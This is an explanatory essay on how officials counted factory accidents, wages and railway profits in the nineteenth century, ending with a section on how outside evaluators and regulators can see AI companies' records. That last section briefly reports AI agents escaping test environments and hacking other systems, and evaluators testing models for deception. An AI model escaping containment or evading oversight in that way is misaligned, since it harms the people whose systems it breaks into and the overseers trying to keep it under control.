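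Morley's 2,000 was harder to defend. Martineau set it against her twelve deaths and called it a monstrous exaggeration. Morley and Dickens replied that they had counted the maimed as well as the dead, and had used "shafts" to mean all unfenced machinery. Household Words then admitted that the figure was wrong, but said it was too low. The inspectors had recorded about 2,000 machinery accidents in half a year, and Morley had left out slight cuts and a few unavoidable mishaps. But a total for all machinery accidents doesn't show how many happened because an owner had broken the fencing law. The government's figure for unfenced shafts was about a fiftieth of Morley's.

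Fielding and Smith compared the two sides' texts and consider Dickens and Morley's use of statistics accurate. Raw thinks Dickens and Morley won the argument despite some statistical inaccuracies. Raw's view fits these figures better.

The owners also argued that the register counted trivial injuries. Martineau wrote that 700 of the accidents were only cut fingers, and that the register included anyone who rubbed off a bit of skin and missed a day's spinning. A low reporting threshold produces a large total that is easy to dismiss. Morley and Dickens answered with the worst injuries. In one half-year, 150 people had lost parts of their right hands, 130 had lost parts of their left hands, and 28 had lost an arm or a leg.

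### Accidents out of how many?

The association's chairman complained that his critics never said how many people worked in factories. He put the number at 700,000. On that basis, 4,000 accidents came to one for every 175 workers, and 42 deaths to about one for every 17,000. He added that coal mines were far more dangerous.

He was right that a comparison between factories and mines needs a denominator. But his included everyone employed in a factory, including people who didn't work near the gearing, so the risk to a man who regularly replaced straps on a moving shaft must have been higher than the average. Another speaker at the association's founding meeting used a less suitable denominator, the 858 fatal accidents that coroners in the factory districts had recorded. He picked out 29 of those deaths, but their share of the total cannot show how risky factory work was, because it doesn't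 take into account how many people worked in factories.

Morley rejected the whole approach in Household Words, pointing out that murder and burglary also affect only a tiny fraction of the population, and that nobody thought this a reason to do without the police. A low death rate does not excuse an owner who could cheaply prevent the deaths, so the cost of prevention mattered more than the number of workers. Household Words printed some costs collected by Sir John Kincaid, the inspector for Scotland. One factory had fenced 350 feet of shafting for £6, another had cased 251 feet for £8 4s, and a third had cased 324 feet in iron for £16 4s, or between about fourpence and a shilling a foot. The first two had each spent less than £10, the lowest fine for failing to fence. These three Scottish mills show that the work was possible, though it may have cost a different amount in Lancashire.

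The inspectors also had better evidence on safety than any national total. About 1,500 of the 2,000 factories in Alexander Redgrave's district, which included Yorkshire, had fitted strap-hooks to some extent, and in six months nobody had reported an accident there from a strap winding round a shaft. All the inspectors said they knew of no such accident where owners had fitted the hooks as recommended. Such deaths continued in Lancashire, where most owners had refused to fit the hooks.

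The two sides also disputed the date of a report. Morley had written that the association would pay its members' fines, and Martineau wrongly accused him of ignoring the report, in which the association promised not to. The report had "July" on its cover, but the chairman had signed it on August 7, after Morley's article came out. Household Words also quoted the recommendation, adopted in March, that the association pay penalties out of its funds.

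In 1856 the Court of Queen's Bench ruled that the duty to fence covered overhead shafts. The owners' association then obtained an act of Parliament that reversed the decision, as *Factory bill*, an encyclopaedia article on these laws, explains. Owners now had to fence only the gearing that women, young people and children were liable to touch. The act did not protect adult men, although Horner had recently reported the deaths of two, aged 22 and 29, whom straps had dragged up to unfenced shafts.

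Martin nevertheless judges the inspectors' campaign for compulsory fencing, which lasted for all of Horner's career, to have been mainly successful. That is reasonable if success means changing the law and persuading owners over several decades, since Parliament soon began extending safety rules to more industries. But we can't confirm it from the accident figures, because each extension also added factories to the count.

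### When employers could keep quiet

In the United States, state bureaus of labour statistics tried to count accidents with much weaker powers. The Massachusetts bureau concluded in 1883 that accident figures varied widely between countries because the countries defined a "serious" injury differently. Ohio's bureau could not enter a workplace without the employer's permission. Employers in Wisconsin and Minnesota had no duty to report accidents, though some in Wisconsin volunteered the information, according to the US Department of Labor's *State Investigations*.

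Some bureaus published descriptions of individual accidents instead. Pennsylvania listed victims alphabetically, with a short note on the cause of each accident. It attributed many accidents to carelessness, and one, in which a girl of fourteen lost four fingers, to "curiosity". Such lists could show what kinds of accident happened, but not how common they were or whether a guard on the machine would have prevented them.

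Ohio did calculate rates for iron-moulders, who cast metal in sand. In 1886 more than 24 in every thousand died, compared with 14.3 in England, and their average age at death was 37, compared with 51. The death rates are the better evidence. A trade that has recently hired many young men has few old workers, so its average age at death will be low even if the work is fairly safe.

In 1899, New York ran one of the first large surveys of industrial accidents. Its bureau asked unions and thousands of employers about accidents over three months, and the replies covered almost half a million workers. Hopkins and Bond reproduce some of the results in *Accidents In Factories*. In metals and machinery, 817 of 123,467 employees were injured between April and June. The bureau multiplied the injuries by four to estimate a yearly total of 3,268, or 26.47 for every thousand employees. The rate for stone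 and clay products was 15.18. This method assumes that injuries were as frequent in the other nine months, which is doubtful for any trade that slows down in winter.

The accident rate in the survey was much higher than in employers' routine reports. The most likely explanation is that employers usually left accidents out of those reports. Leaving them out of a survey is harder, because the employer has to answer a direct question about a fixed period. With routine reports, an official who hears nothing from a factory can't tell whether it had no accidents or didn't report them. The New York bureau thought American accident figures were so incomplete that no statistician had tried to use them to compare the dangers of different occupations.

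Many factory accidents went unreported even when the law required employers to report them. In April 1964, 120 years after Britain introduced this requirement, officials compared successful claims for industrial injury benefit with the accidents that employers had reported to the factory inspectorate. Kipling and Gow found that about 38 percent of the accidents that seemed reportable were missing from employers' reports. If that month was typical, the true number of reportable accidents was at least 1.6 times the number reported, and higher still if some injured workers neither claimed the benefit nor appeared in their employer's reports.

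### Illness that followed workers home

Illness was harder to count than accidents, partly because it often became serious only after a worker had left. When the Massachusetts bureau tried to measure how textile mills affected health, it found that few people died while employed in the mills. It concluded that workers left when they felt their health failing. Unless they then died in a company hospital, nobody recorded the death as work-related.

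A mill could therefore look healthy even if it made many people ill, because the sick workers left. If ten of its hundred workers fell sick and left every year, and healthy recruits replaced them, a visiting doctor would find almost everyone well. After ten years, a hundred people would have lost their health there.

New Jersey's bureau made the most ambitious attempt to study how a man's years in a trade affected his health and lifespan. From 1889 to 1895 it collected figures on workers' health in sixteen trades. Investigators often went from house to house, and several unions supplied records of their members' deaths. The first instalment filled 300 pages. For each trade, the bureau tried to relate workers' ages and years of service to the age at which their health had begun to decline.

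The Department of Labor calls the study "basically a 'noble failure'". Workers could only guess when their health had started to fail, whereas they could date an injury such as a broken arm. The bureau also didn't try to separate the effects of work from those of diet and housing. If potters lived in worse houses than printers, for example, they might have been less healthy even if their work was equally safe. A recent influx of young, vigorous workers distorted the results for textiles.

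The workers' own comments suggest that the tables missed harms that took years to develop. A plumber told the investigators that few men lasted thirty years in his trade, because rheumatism stiffened their joints and forced them to quit. A painter said that disease came on so gradually that men did not realise the danger until they were "far gone". To measure either effect, the bureau would have had to follow the same men for decades, even after they changed jobs, and compare them with men from similar homes in other trades.

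## How did the first statistical bureaus survive their opponents?

The American bureaus that tried to count accidents and sick workers mostly copied one office, the Massachusetts Bureau of Statistics of Labor, which the state created in 1869. Its first officers hoped to prove that the wage system was unjust, and within four years they had made enemies of bankers, manufacturers and landlords. Carroll Wright, who replaced them, won the trust of employers and took his methods to a new federal bureau, but he gave up the question his predecessors cared about most. Officials who studied the railways responded to opposition differently, by obtaining legal control over how the companies kept their books.

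### A concession to labour voters

Unions believed workers were not getting their share of the country's growing wealth but had no way to prove it, so they wanted official figures (Karabell, 2014, *How counting the unemployed started as a progressive reform*). *Carroll Wright and Labor Reform* (Leiby, 1960), the main source on the Massachusetts bureau, describes three legislative inquiries into working hours between 1865 and 1867, which campaigners for an eight-hour day had demanded. The 1866 inquiry sent out 2,000 circulars and received 80 letters in reply. It rejected an eight-hour law but suggested that the state could at least provide accurate statistics.

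Nothing came of this until 1869, when the legislature refused to incorporate the Knights of St. Crispin, a shoemakers' union that wanted to buy coal and groceries in bulk for its members. The refusal caused an outcry. On June 22, two days before the session ended, legislators created the bureau without debate or a recorded vote.

Mass Moments' *Massachusetts Bureau of Labor Statistics is Established* credits lobbying by Wendell Phillips, a former leader of the antislavery movement, and George McNeill, a labour organiser, for the bureau's creation. Leiby thinks legislators mainly wanted to placate labour voters, and *The First Hundred Years*, a history of the later federal bureau, also links the decision to the growing strength of a labour reform party. Both lobbying and electoral worries could have played a part, but the lack of debate suggests that few legislators had thought about what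 the office would do. It did not placate labour voters at first. The Crispins distrusted it, and that November a Labor Reform party only three weeks old won a tenth of the vote.

The governor appointed Henry Oliver as chief, and Oliver made McNeill his deputy. Oliver had managed a cotton mill and then enforced the state's school laws for factory children. He had just quit that job in disgust because he could not get a single conviction. McNeill had gone to work in a mill at the age of ten and was president of the Boston Eight-Hour League. Both men thought the economy needed radical change and expected that people who saw the facts would demand a different way of paying for work.

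### Long questionnaires and no address list

Nobody had a list of the state's employers or workers. Oliver put together a list of manufacturers from information that town assessors volunteered. To find workers he advertised and wrote to people who had shown an interest, but he admitted that those who answered were more thoughtful than the average worker.

He sent employers two questionnaires with a total of 122 questions, and workers a third with 127. Answering took hours and an unusual memory for detail, and an employer might have to admit to breaking the law. Few people replied. The bureau also held public hearings, but employers were even less willing to testify under oath than to fill in a form. Most workers stayed away, either from apathy or, as the officers suspected, from fear.

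The bureau had its greatest early success when it described some notorious Boston tenements, naming the owners and giving their earnings. Newspapers took up the story, and a citizens' committee ended the worst conditions. The bureau needed no sample for this, because one well-documented building was reason enough to repair it, but the description did not show how most workers lived.

Wages were much harder to measure. The officers' first averages lumped together very different kinds of worker. By their fourth report, in 1873, they used a more elaborate method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers' books in one trade give daily wages of 50 cents for youths, $1 for women and $2 for men. The officers used only the ratios between these wages, so if a youth really earned x a day, a woman earned 2x and a man 4x. With 100 youths, 200 women and 300 men, the daily payroll would be 100x +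 400x + 1,200x, or 1,700x. If the trade paid $229,500 in wages over 300 working days, its daily payroll was $765, and x was 45 cents. Men therefore earned $1.80 a day, or $540 a year, rather than the $2 a day in the books.

The method was ingenious because it started from the money employers had paid. But it assumed that everyone fell short of the stated wage by the same proportion. If men had worked all year and women only half of it, the calculation would have spread the loss over both.

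### Who owned the money in the savings banks?

Defenders of the existing system used a simpler measure of how workers were doing, the deposits in savings banks. These were growing fast, which seemed to prove that workers could save if they wanted to. The bureau replied in its third report, in 1872, that much of the money did not belong to workers. More than half had come in deposits of over $300, which the officers thought no worker could afford, and one-seventh of the depositors owned half of the total.

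If these figures were right, total deposits were a poor measure of workers' savings. Suppose seven people together have $2,800 in a bank. The average is $400, but if one person owns half, the other six average only about $233. The total could also double without any of those six saving more.

The officers also accused the rich of avoiding tax by using banks founded for the poor, and the banks of reserving their loans for speculators. They also said that bank managers had obstructed them. Some managers had given their occupation as "teamster", on the grounds that they drove their own carriages.

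A special committee of the legislature disputed the bureau's figures. All of its members were officers of savings banks, and they had even less data than the bureau. Neither side had a representative sample, so neither could settle the dispute. The bureau would have overstated the share of rich depositors if its data came mostly from banks where merchants kept their money, and the committee could have understated it by relying on a few banks in mill towns. The committee's conflict of interest was a good reason to doubt its choice of figures, but it did not make the bureau's figures correct.

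By then the bureau had few supporters. Critics called its account of working conditions a libel on Massachusetts. Members of Congress quoted it, which embarrassed the state's political leaders, who supported high tariffs. Even people who approved of having a bureau complained that the officers forced their facts to fit their theories. The labour movement did not help, because Phillips thought the bureau too close to the campaigners for an eight-hour day, who attacked the rest of the movement. The Labor Reform party collapsed in 1872.

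The state kept the bureau anyway. Governor William Washburn said in 1873 that the remedy for a biased investigation was a more thorough one. According to Leiby, the bureau survived because its officers had made serious charges with some evidence, and abolishing it would have left those charges unanswered. When the officers' terms expired that May, Washburn replaced them with Wright.

### Agents who read the books

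Wright was a patent lawyer and former state senator with no ties to the labour movement. He took the post to further his political career, and ran for Congress three times without success. He sought advice from Francis Walker, the economist who had directed the federal census of 1870. Walker told him that the office must prove itself "superior alike to partisan dictation and to the seductions of theory", and urged him to disconnect it from politics. Walker thought that choosing what to investigate would be easy once the public trusted the bureau.

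Wright tested postal questionnaires, found them inadequate, and instead sent agents who interviewed employers and filled in the form themselves. Employers who had ignored the bureau's letters opened their account books to these agents. A pay book is better evidence than a manager's memory, and the agent could ask what an entry meant. Wright also printed the individual returns before the tables he had calculated from them, so that anyone could check the arithmetic.

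Wright went back to the savings banks with these methods. For several months the banks kept a special account of deposits and depositors under the bureau's supervision, which gave both sides the records they had lacked. The banks cooperated because Oliver and McNeill's original charges were so serious. The charges therefore helped Wright get better data than Oliver and McNeill had been able to get.

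Agents interviewed 397 families for a study of family budgets. Wright had selected the families by size, occupation and part of the state. He usually added little commentary. When he compared wages and prices in Massachusetts with those in Europe, for example, he left readers to work out who was better off. But he wrote in the budget study that the public should disapprove of wages too low to live on, and that in special cases the law should support that disapproval.

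The state census of 1875, which Wright directed, gave him a much larger sample. From 80,893 returns he calculated that men earned an average of $2.01 a day and $482.72 a year. If both averages describe the same men, they worked about 240 days a year. Much of the dispute over how workers lived depended on the days they went without work. Writers at the time often estimated a worker's income by multiplying a weekly wage by 52, which for a six-day week at $2.01 a day gives $627, or 30 percent too much.

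Some experts doubted Wright's methods. Robert Giffen, who ran the equivalent British office, said in 1892 that he would trust nobody in the world with some of the inquiries American agents made. His remark appears in *Carroll Wright*, a chapter in the federal bureau's own history. The economist John Commons, who worked with Wright for a time, thought the agents copied figures accurately but did not understand their purpose. Leiby believes this was true only of the junior clerks. Giffen's criticism is harder to answer, because printing the returns let readers check the calculations but not whether an agent had recorded the right number.

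### The vote to abolish

The bureau came closest to abolition under its neutral chief. A motion to close it failed in 1875. The next year the lower house of the legislature voted to close the bureau, which survived only because the Senate decisively rejected the motion.

Some legislators opposed a labour bureau on principle, and others disliked the cost. Many agreed with Wright, who had himself said that a thorough census would leave the bureau with little to do. He wanted to turn it into a general statistical office for the state government, but the legislature also declined to pass a bill to do that in 1878.

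Neutrality helped save the bureau, but so did its political origins. Leiby notes that politicians were reluctant to change even its name or official character, because they had created it to please labour voters. Wright's methods mattered more for winning over its opponents. By 1876 he could report that most of the business groups once hostile to the bureau had become friendly. They especially liked his surveys of industrial production, because states could use the figures to advertise their progress and attract investment.

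### Counting the unemployed in 1878

The depression after the financial panic of 1873 gave Wright a chance to show how useful neutral figures could be. He dismissed one estimate, that three million Americans were out of work, as a wild guess. Public Seminar's *The Unemployment Rate Is Not a Fact* (2019) reports that he thought the country had "industrial hypochondria". In 1878 he made the first official count of the unemployed in Massachusetts.

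Wright's count covered only men over eighteen, though the state's textile industry also depended on women and younger workers. If a mill with 200 men, 300 women and 100 children closed, the count could include at most 200 of the 600 people who lost their jobs. It would also have been a poor guide to how many people had too little work. Wright's later study of railway payrolls found that 160,739 men had done work that about 66,600 could have done full-time. Some of them probably had other jobs for the rest of the year, but a count of men with no work at all would have missed those who had no other job.

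According to Leiby, the survey showed that conditions were much better than anyone had thought, and businessmen became more receptive to Wright's argument that facts calm agitators. Wright had good reason to demand evidence for the figure of three million. But a low count of unemployed men was weak evidence that workers in general had little to complain about, and part of his aim had been to disprove the larger number. A statistician can introduce bias by choosing whom to count, even if he counts them accurately and adds no commentary.

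The modern definition of unemployment counts people who have no work but are actively looking for it. *Origins of the Unemployment Rate* (Card, 2011) traces it to research at two federal agencies in the late 1930s. Under this definition, a woman who had lost her job at the mill and was looking for another would count as unemployed. The definition still leaves out anyone who has given up looking.

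### From Boston to Washington

*The AFL and a National BLS* (1982) recounts that Pennsylvania, Missouri and Ohio had copied the Massachusetts bureau by 1878, when the Knights of Labor, a national labour organisation, called for a federal one. Congress created a Bureau of Labor in June 1884, a few months before a close presidential election. Opponents had argued that existing offices already collected such statistics and that the bill was an empty gesture.

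Supporters expected the new commissioner to speak for labour, but Congress rejected an amendment that would have given the post to the head of the Knights. President Chester Arthur nominated John Jarrett, an ironworkers' leader, and the Senate confirmed him. Arthur then refused to let Jarrett take office after learning that he had backed a rival for the Republican nomination and attacked the president's private character. A government memorandum on the other candidates called Wright an excellent statistician who "will not especially gratify labor". Arthur appointed him in January 1885, and Wright held the post for twenty years.

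Wright had three rules for the federal bureau. Agents collected the data in person, employers answered voluntarily, and the bureau never identified them. He opposed compulsory returns because he thought enforcing them would make enemies of the businessmen whose books he needed. In 1898 he telegraphed a businessman in San Francisco that he would not give the names of firms even to a senator. Karabell relates that when a congressional committee later threatened to subpoena data on individual car makers, Ethelbert Stewart, one of Wright's successors, said he would burn the records first.

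Relying on voluntary answers could bias the bureau's wage figures. When a firm refused, the bureau substituted another, and if the worst employers were the most likely to refuse, the replacements would have made wages look higher than they were. Refusals became rarer over time, which would have reduced any such error. Confidentiality also meant that the bureau could no longer shame a particular owner, as Oliver and McNeill had done with the Boston landlords.

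### What Wright stopped asking

Oliver and McNeill had wanted to know whether the wage system was just, so they tried to find out what share of production went to workers and whether it was enough. Wright, who saw no basic injustice in the system, dropped this question. In 1877 he wrote that the bureau could not solve the labour question because "it is not solvable". He saw it as a long series of smaller problems, such as prison labour or drunkenness, and thought the bureau's job was to supply facts about each.

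When critics complained that Wright's reports never explained anything, he reasonably asked how statistics could do so. His own studies found that many families could not manage without their children's earnings. Suppose a father earns $400 a year, the family spends $480, and a child earns the difference. These figures show that the family relies on the child, but not whether wages are too low, rents are too high or the family could live on less. Near the end of his career, Wright still refused to let the bureau become an "instrument of propagandism" for reform, according to *The First Hundred Years*.

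But Wright also avoided questions he could have answered with a simple count. Between 1874 and 1877, Massachusetts limited women and children in factories to ten hours' work a day, strengthened its school law and introduced safety rules. Leiby describes enforcement as notoriously lax. The bureau could have counted how many factories obeyed, but Wright thought this was a job for the police or the legislature and would harm his statistical work. Britain's factory inspectors, by contrast, were responsible for enforcement, and they described in their reports how owners got round the law.

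In Washington, Wright planned a large inquiry into the work of Black Americans. He could probably have gone ahead without permission, but he asked the secretary of the interior, Lucius Lamar, a Democrat from Mississippi. Lamar thought the study worthwhile, but said there would be "the devil to pay" in the South if people learned that he had approved it. Wright later asked President Benjamin Harrison, who found the subject delicate, and Wright was reportedly still seeking approval under Grover Cleveland in the mid-1890s. The bureau published some shorter studies but never made the full inquiry. Its methods would have allowed it, but Wright, who had started by keeping the office out of politics, let political objections stop the work.

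Even neutral facts on approved subjects could fail to settle an argument. Wright hoped to give tariff policy a scientific basis by comparing production costs in America and Europe. His staff worked on this for three years and filled 4,293 pages, but Leiby found no sign that it changed the debate. Another study, of publicly and privately owned utilities, found that conditions varied too much for a fair comparison and that good management mattered more than who owned the plant. A state official from Maryland complained that he and his colleagues had discussed the report a dozen times and still could not reach a conclusion.

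### Making the railways keep the same books

Wright could rely on goodwill partly because his figures seldom cost employers money, but railway figures could lead directly to lower rates. According to *President Roosevelt's Railroad Policy* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1905), a Senate committee found in 1886 that railways charged too much on local routes where they had no competition, and gave favoured customers special rates and secret rebates. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned unreasonable rates and unfair discrimination, made railways publish their charges, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. The economist Henry Carter Adams ran the commission's statistical work and campaigned for all railways to keep their accounts the same way.

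Without uniform accounts, nobody could compare two railways' profits. Suppose two railways each take in $10 million and spend $6 million on running trains and $2 million on heavier rails. If Railway A records the rails as a running cost and Railway B records them as an investment, A reports a profit of $2 million and B reports $4 million.

| | Railway A | Railway B |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | $10 million | $10 million |
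| Recorded running costs | $8 million | $6 million |
| Recorded profit | $2 million | $4 million |
| Return on $50 million of property | 4 percent | 8 percent |

The two businesses are identical, but Railway A could claim to be short of money while Railway B's customers demanded lower rates. A company could even switch methods from year to year, depending on whether it wanted to impress investors or the commission.

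Rates were no easier to compare. If the published charge for shipping a barrel of oil was $1 and a favoured refiner got 30 cents back, he paid 70 cents. A clerk could record the refund as compensation for damaged goods, and every customer would appear in the books to have paid the same. Railways also ran passengers and freight over the same track, so a company could make a high freight rate look necessary by assigning more of the track's upkeep to freight.

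The 1887 act let the commission ask for annual reports, but these were of little use if each company kept its books as it liked. Railways also fought the commission in court. Gordon writes in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* that a series of Supreme Court defeats left it with few effective powers, and that abuses remained common even after Congress passed a law against rebates in 1903. When Congress considered letting the commission set rates, defenders of the railways warned that this would reduce wages and dividends.

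Congress strengthened the commission in June 1906 with *An Act To amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"* (1906), known as the Hepburn Act. The commission could now prescribe the form of every account and record a railway kept, including traffic records, and its examiners could inspect the books at any time. The act addressed hidden rebates directly by making it illegal for a railway to keep any other set of books. The commission could also demand monthly reports, and the attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply.

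The Hepburn Act made it expensive for a railway to keep hiding evidence. A railway that refused to keep the prescribed accounts or to show them was fined $500 a day, which after forty days reached $20,000, the largest fine for a single rebate. Anyone who falsified an entry could go to prison for up to three years. In Britain in 1833, a factory owner had risked a smaller fine for obstructing an inspector than for breaking the rules on hours.

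To protect legitimate secrets, the act also set a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison for any examiner who, without permission, revealed what he had seen. But the annual reports were public records, and courts could accept their figures as evidence. Wright had promised employers that nobody would learn which figures were theirs, whereas the commission needed to know which railway had earned what. Compulsion was also more practical for railways, because they were large companies that already kept detailed books and had legal duties to the public. Wright would have had to impose it on thousands of small workshops.

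Uniform accounts made profits comparable, but they could not show what profit was reasonable. The Hepburn Act let the commission set maximum rates after a hearing, but Gordon points out that it gave no standard for judging them. The courts kept applying their own rule that a railway was entitled to a fair return on the value of its property. A railway could no longer hide its profits, but it could still argue that its property was worth more, which would make the same profit a lower return. A profit of $4 million is 8 percent on property worth $50 million but 5 percent on property worth $80 million.

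## What do AI companies know, and how could public bodies see it?

Much of what governments want to know about AI is already in the records of the companies that sell it. A company that runs a chatbot can see what people use it for, roughly where those people are, and which businesses pay for it. It has the results of its safety tests, including tests of models it has not released, and some record of what went wrong inside the company. It also knows how much computing power it uses and how it divides that between research and serving customers. Customer surveys can't supply most of this because customers don't know it.

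Outsiders can reach these records by six routes. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who can check the answer | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The company | Nobody outside, unless the company agrees | The company |
| Research contract | Researchers, within limits the company accepts | Researchers with a contract | Sometimes the company, depending on the contract |
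| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, within an agreed scope | The evaluators | The company can remove details and sometimes ask for a delay |
| Compulsory statistical survey | A statistical agency | The agency, using other official records | Not the company, but the agency must withhold figures that identify a firm |
| Legal access for vetted researchers | Researchers, if a regulator approves | Other researchers with approval | Not the company, though it can contest the request for data |
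| Inspection | A public authority | The authority's own staff | The authority, within the limits of secrecy laws |

### Reports and research contracts

A company decides what to include in a voluntary report. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, asked companies in a questionnaire whether they had commissioned outside tests of a model before release. OpenAI replied that government institutes and private organisations had tested its o3 model, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

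A report can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. That wording would also fit a factor of 1.5, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, one of the organisations that reviewed the July break-in at Hugging Face, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

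Outside review can improve such a report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But Anthropic had chosen both to write the report and to let METR review it.

Under a research contract, a company lets particular researchers analyse its records. The payroll firm ADP has such a contract with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. According to the National Academies, the two publish a national employment report on the Wednesday before the official figures, based on weekly data from more than half a million companies. The researchers can ask questions that ADP never thought of, but ADP decides who gets access. When another team's study pointed to remote work rather than AI, the Stanford economists could rerun its analysis on ADP's records,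 but the other team would need ADP's agreement to rerun the Stanford analysis.

Contracts can also bias research as a whole, even if each study is sound. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics warns that few companies are willing to share data, and that those that cut jobs after adopting AI may be the least willing. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 30 of them cut jobs. If 3 of those 30 share their data, along with 35 of the other 70, researchers will find job cuts in 3 of 38 firms, or 8 percent, when the true share is 30 percent.

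The National Academies suggest giving companies more reason to take part, for example by letting them learn about themselves from the combined data. This might attract more companies, but probably not those with something to hide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release is not enough. It points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Late tests also miss how a model behaves when the company uses it internally and how staff respond to warnings.

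Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started to give a six-person METR team access similar to its employees'. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

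Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it had announced. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

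In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a different task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run.

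Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, selected internal tests and many records from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether they get anything more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

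Transluce cannot publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI, although those results would give the public the earliest warning. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but no public body will. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

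Other safety researchers find these limits too strict. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

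Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the industry, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about dismissal is hard to answer, because an evaluator who expects to return has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel. The social ties are a weaker objection, since METR criticised Anthropic's February report and disclosed the redactions in November.

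These assessments also can't yet serve as an indicator, because each covers different systems under different terms, and comparing two of them can't show whether a risk has grown. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The closest to a repeatable assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. If METR repeated it every year with the same questions, officials could compare results across companies and years.

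### Access without the company's consent

A statistical agency with compulsory powers could require every large AI provider to report, for instance, how many tokens it sold to each industry each quarter. The agency would set the definitions itself and could check one company's answers against another's. If a developer reported paying a cloud company $5 billion for computing power, the cloud company should report receiving the same amount.

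Title 13, a US law, protects what businesses tell the Census Bureau, and Brookings suggests similar protection for data from AI companies. The bureau may use the answers only for statistics and may not publish anything that identifies a firm. That makes honest answers more likely, but it also means that if a company's answers revealed a dangerous incident, the bureau could not pass them to a safety regulator.

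Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers their own legal route to platforms' data. They apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and make their results available free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

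This is a large improvement on a research contract, because a platform can't choose only friendly researchers, and a second team can apply to check the first team's work. But the law covers only services the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must also concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Researchers could use the law to study whether a designated chatbot misleads voters, but not to find out how many tokens law firms buy, because software that businesses connect directly to a model is not such a platform.

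### The Commission and the models nobody has released

The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets it demand documents, appoint independent experts, and examine a model through its interface or source code. These powers cover the model and its documents, but not the company's premises, which a factory inspector could enter. Still, the Commission decides what to ask, and a company can't end the inquiry by ceasing to cooperate.

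By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover these events. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, an agent's escape from a test of an unreleased model falls under that exemption.

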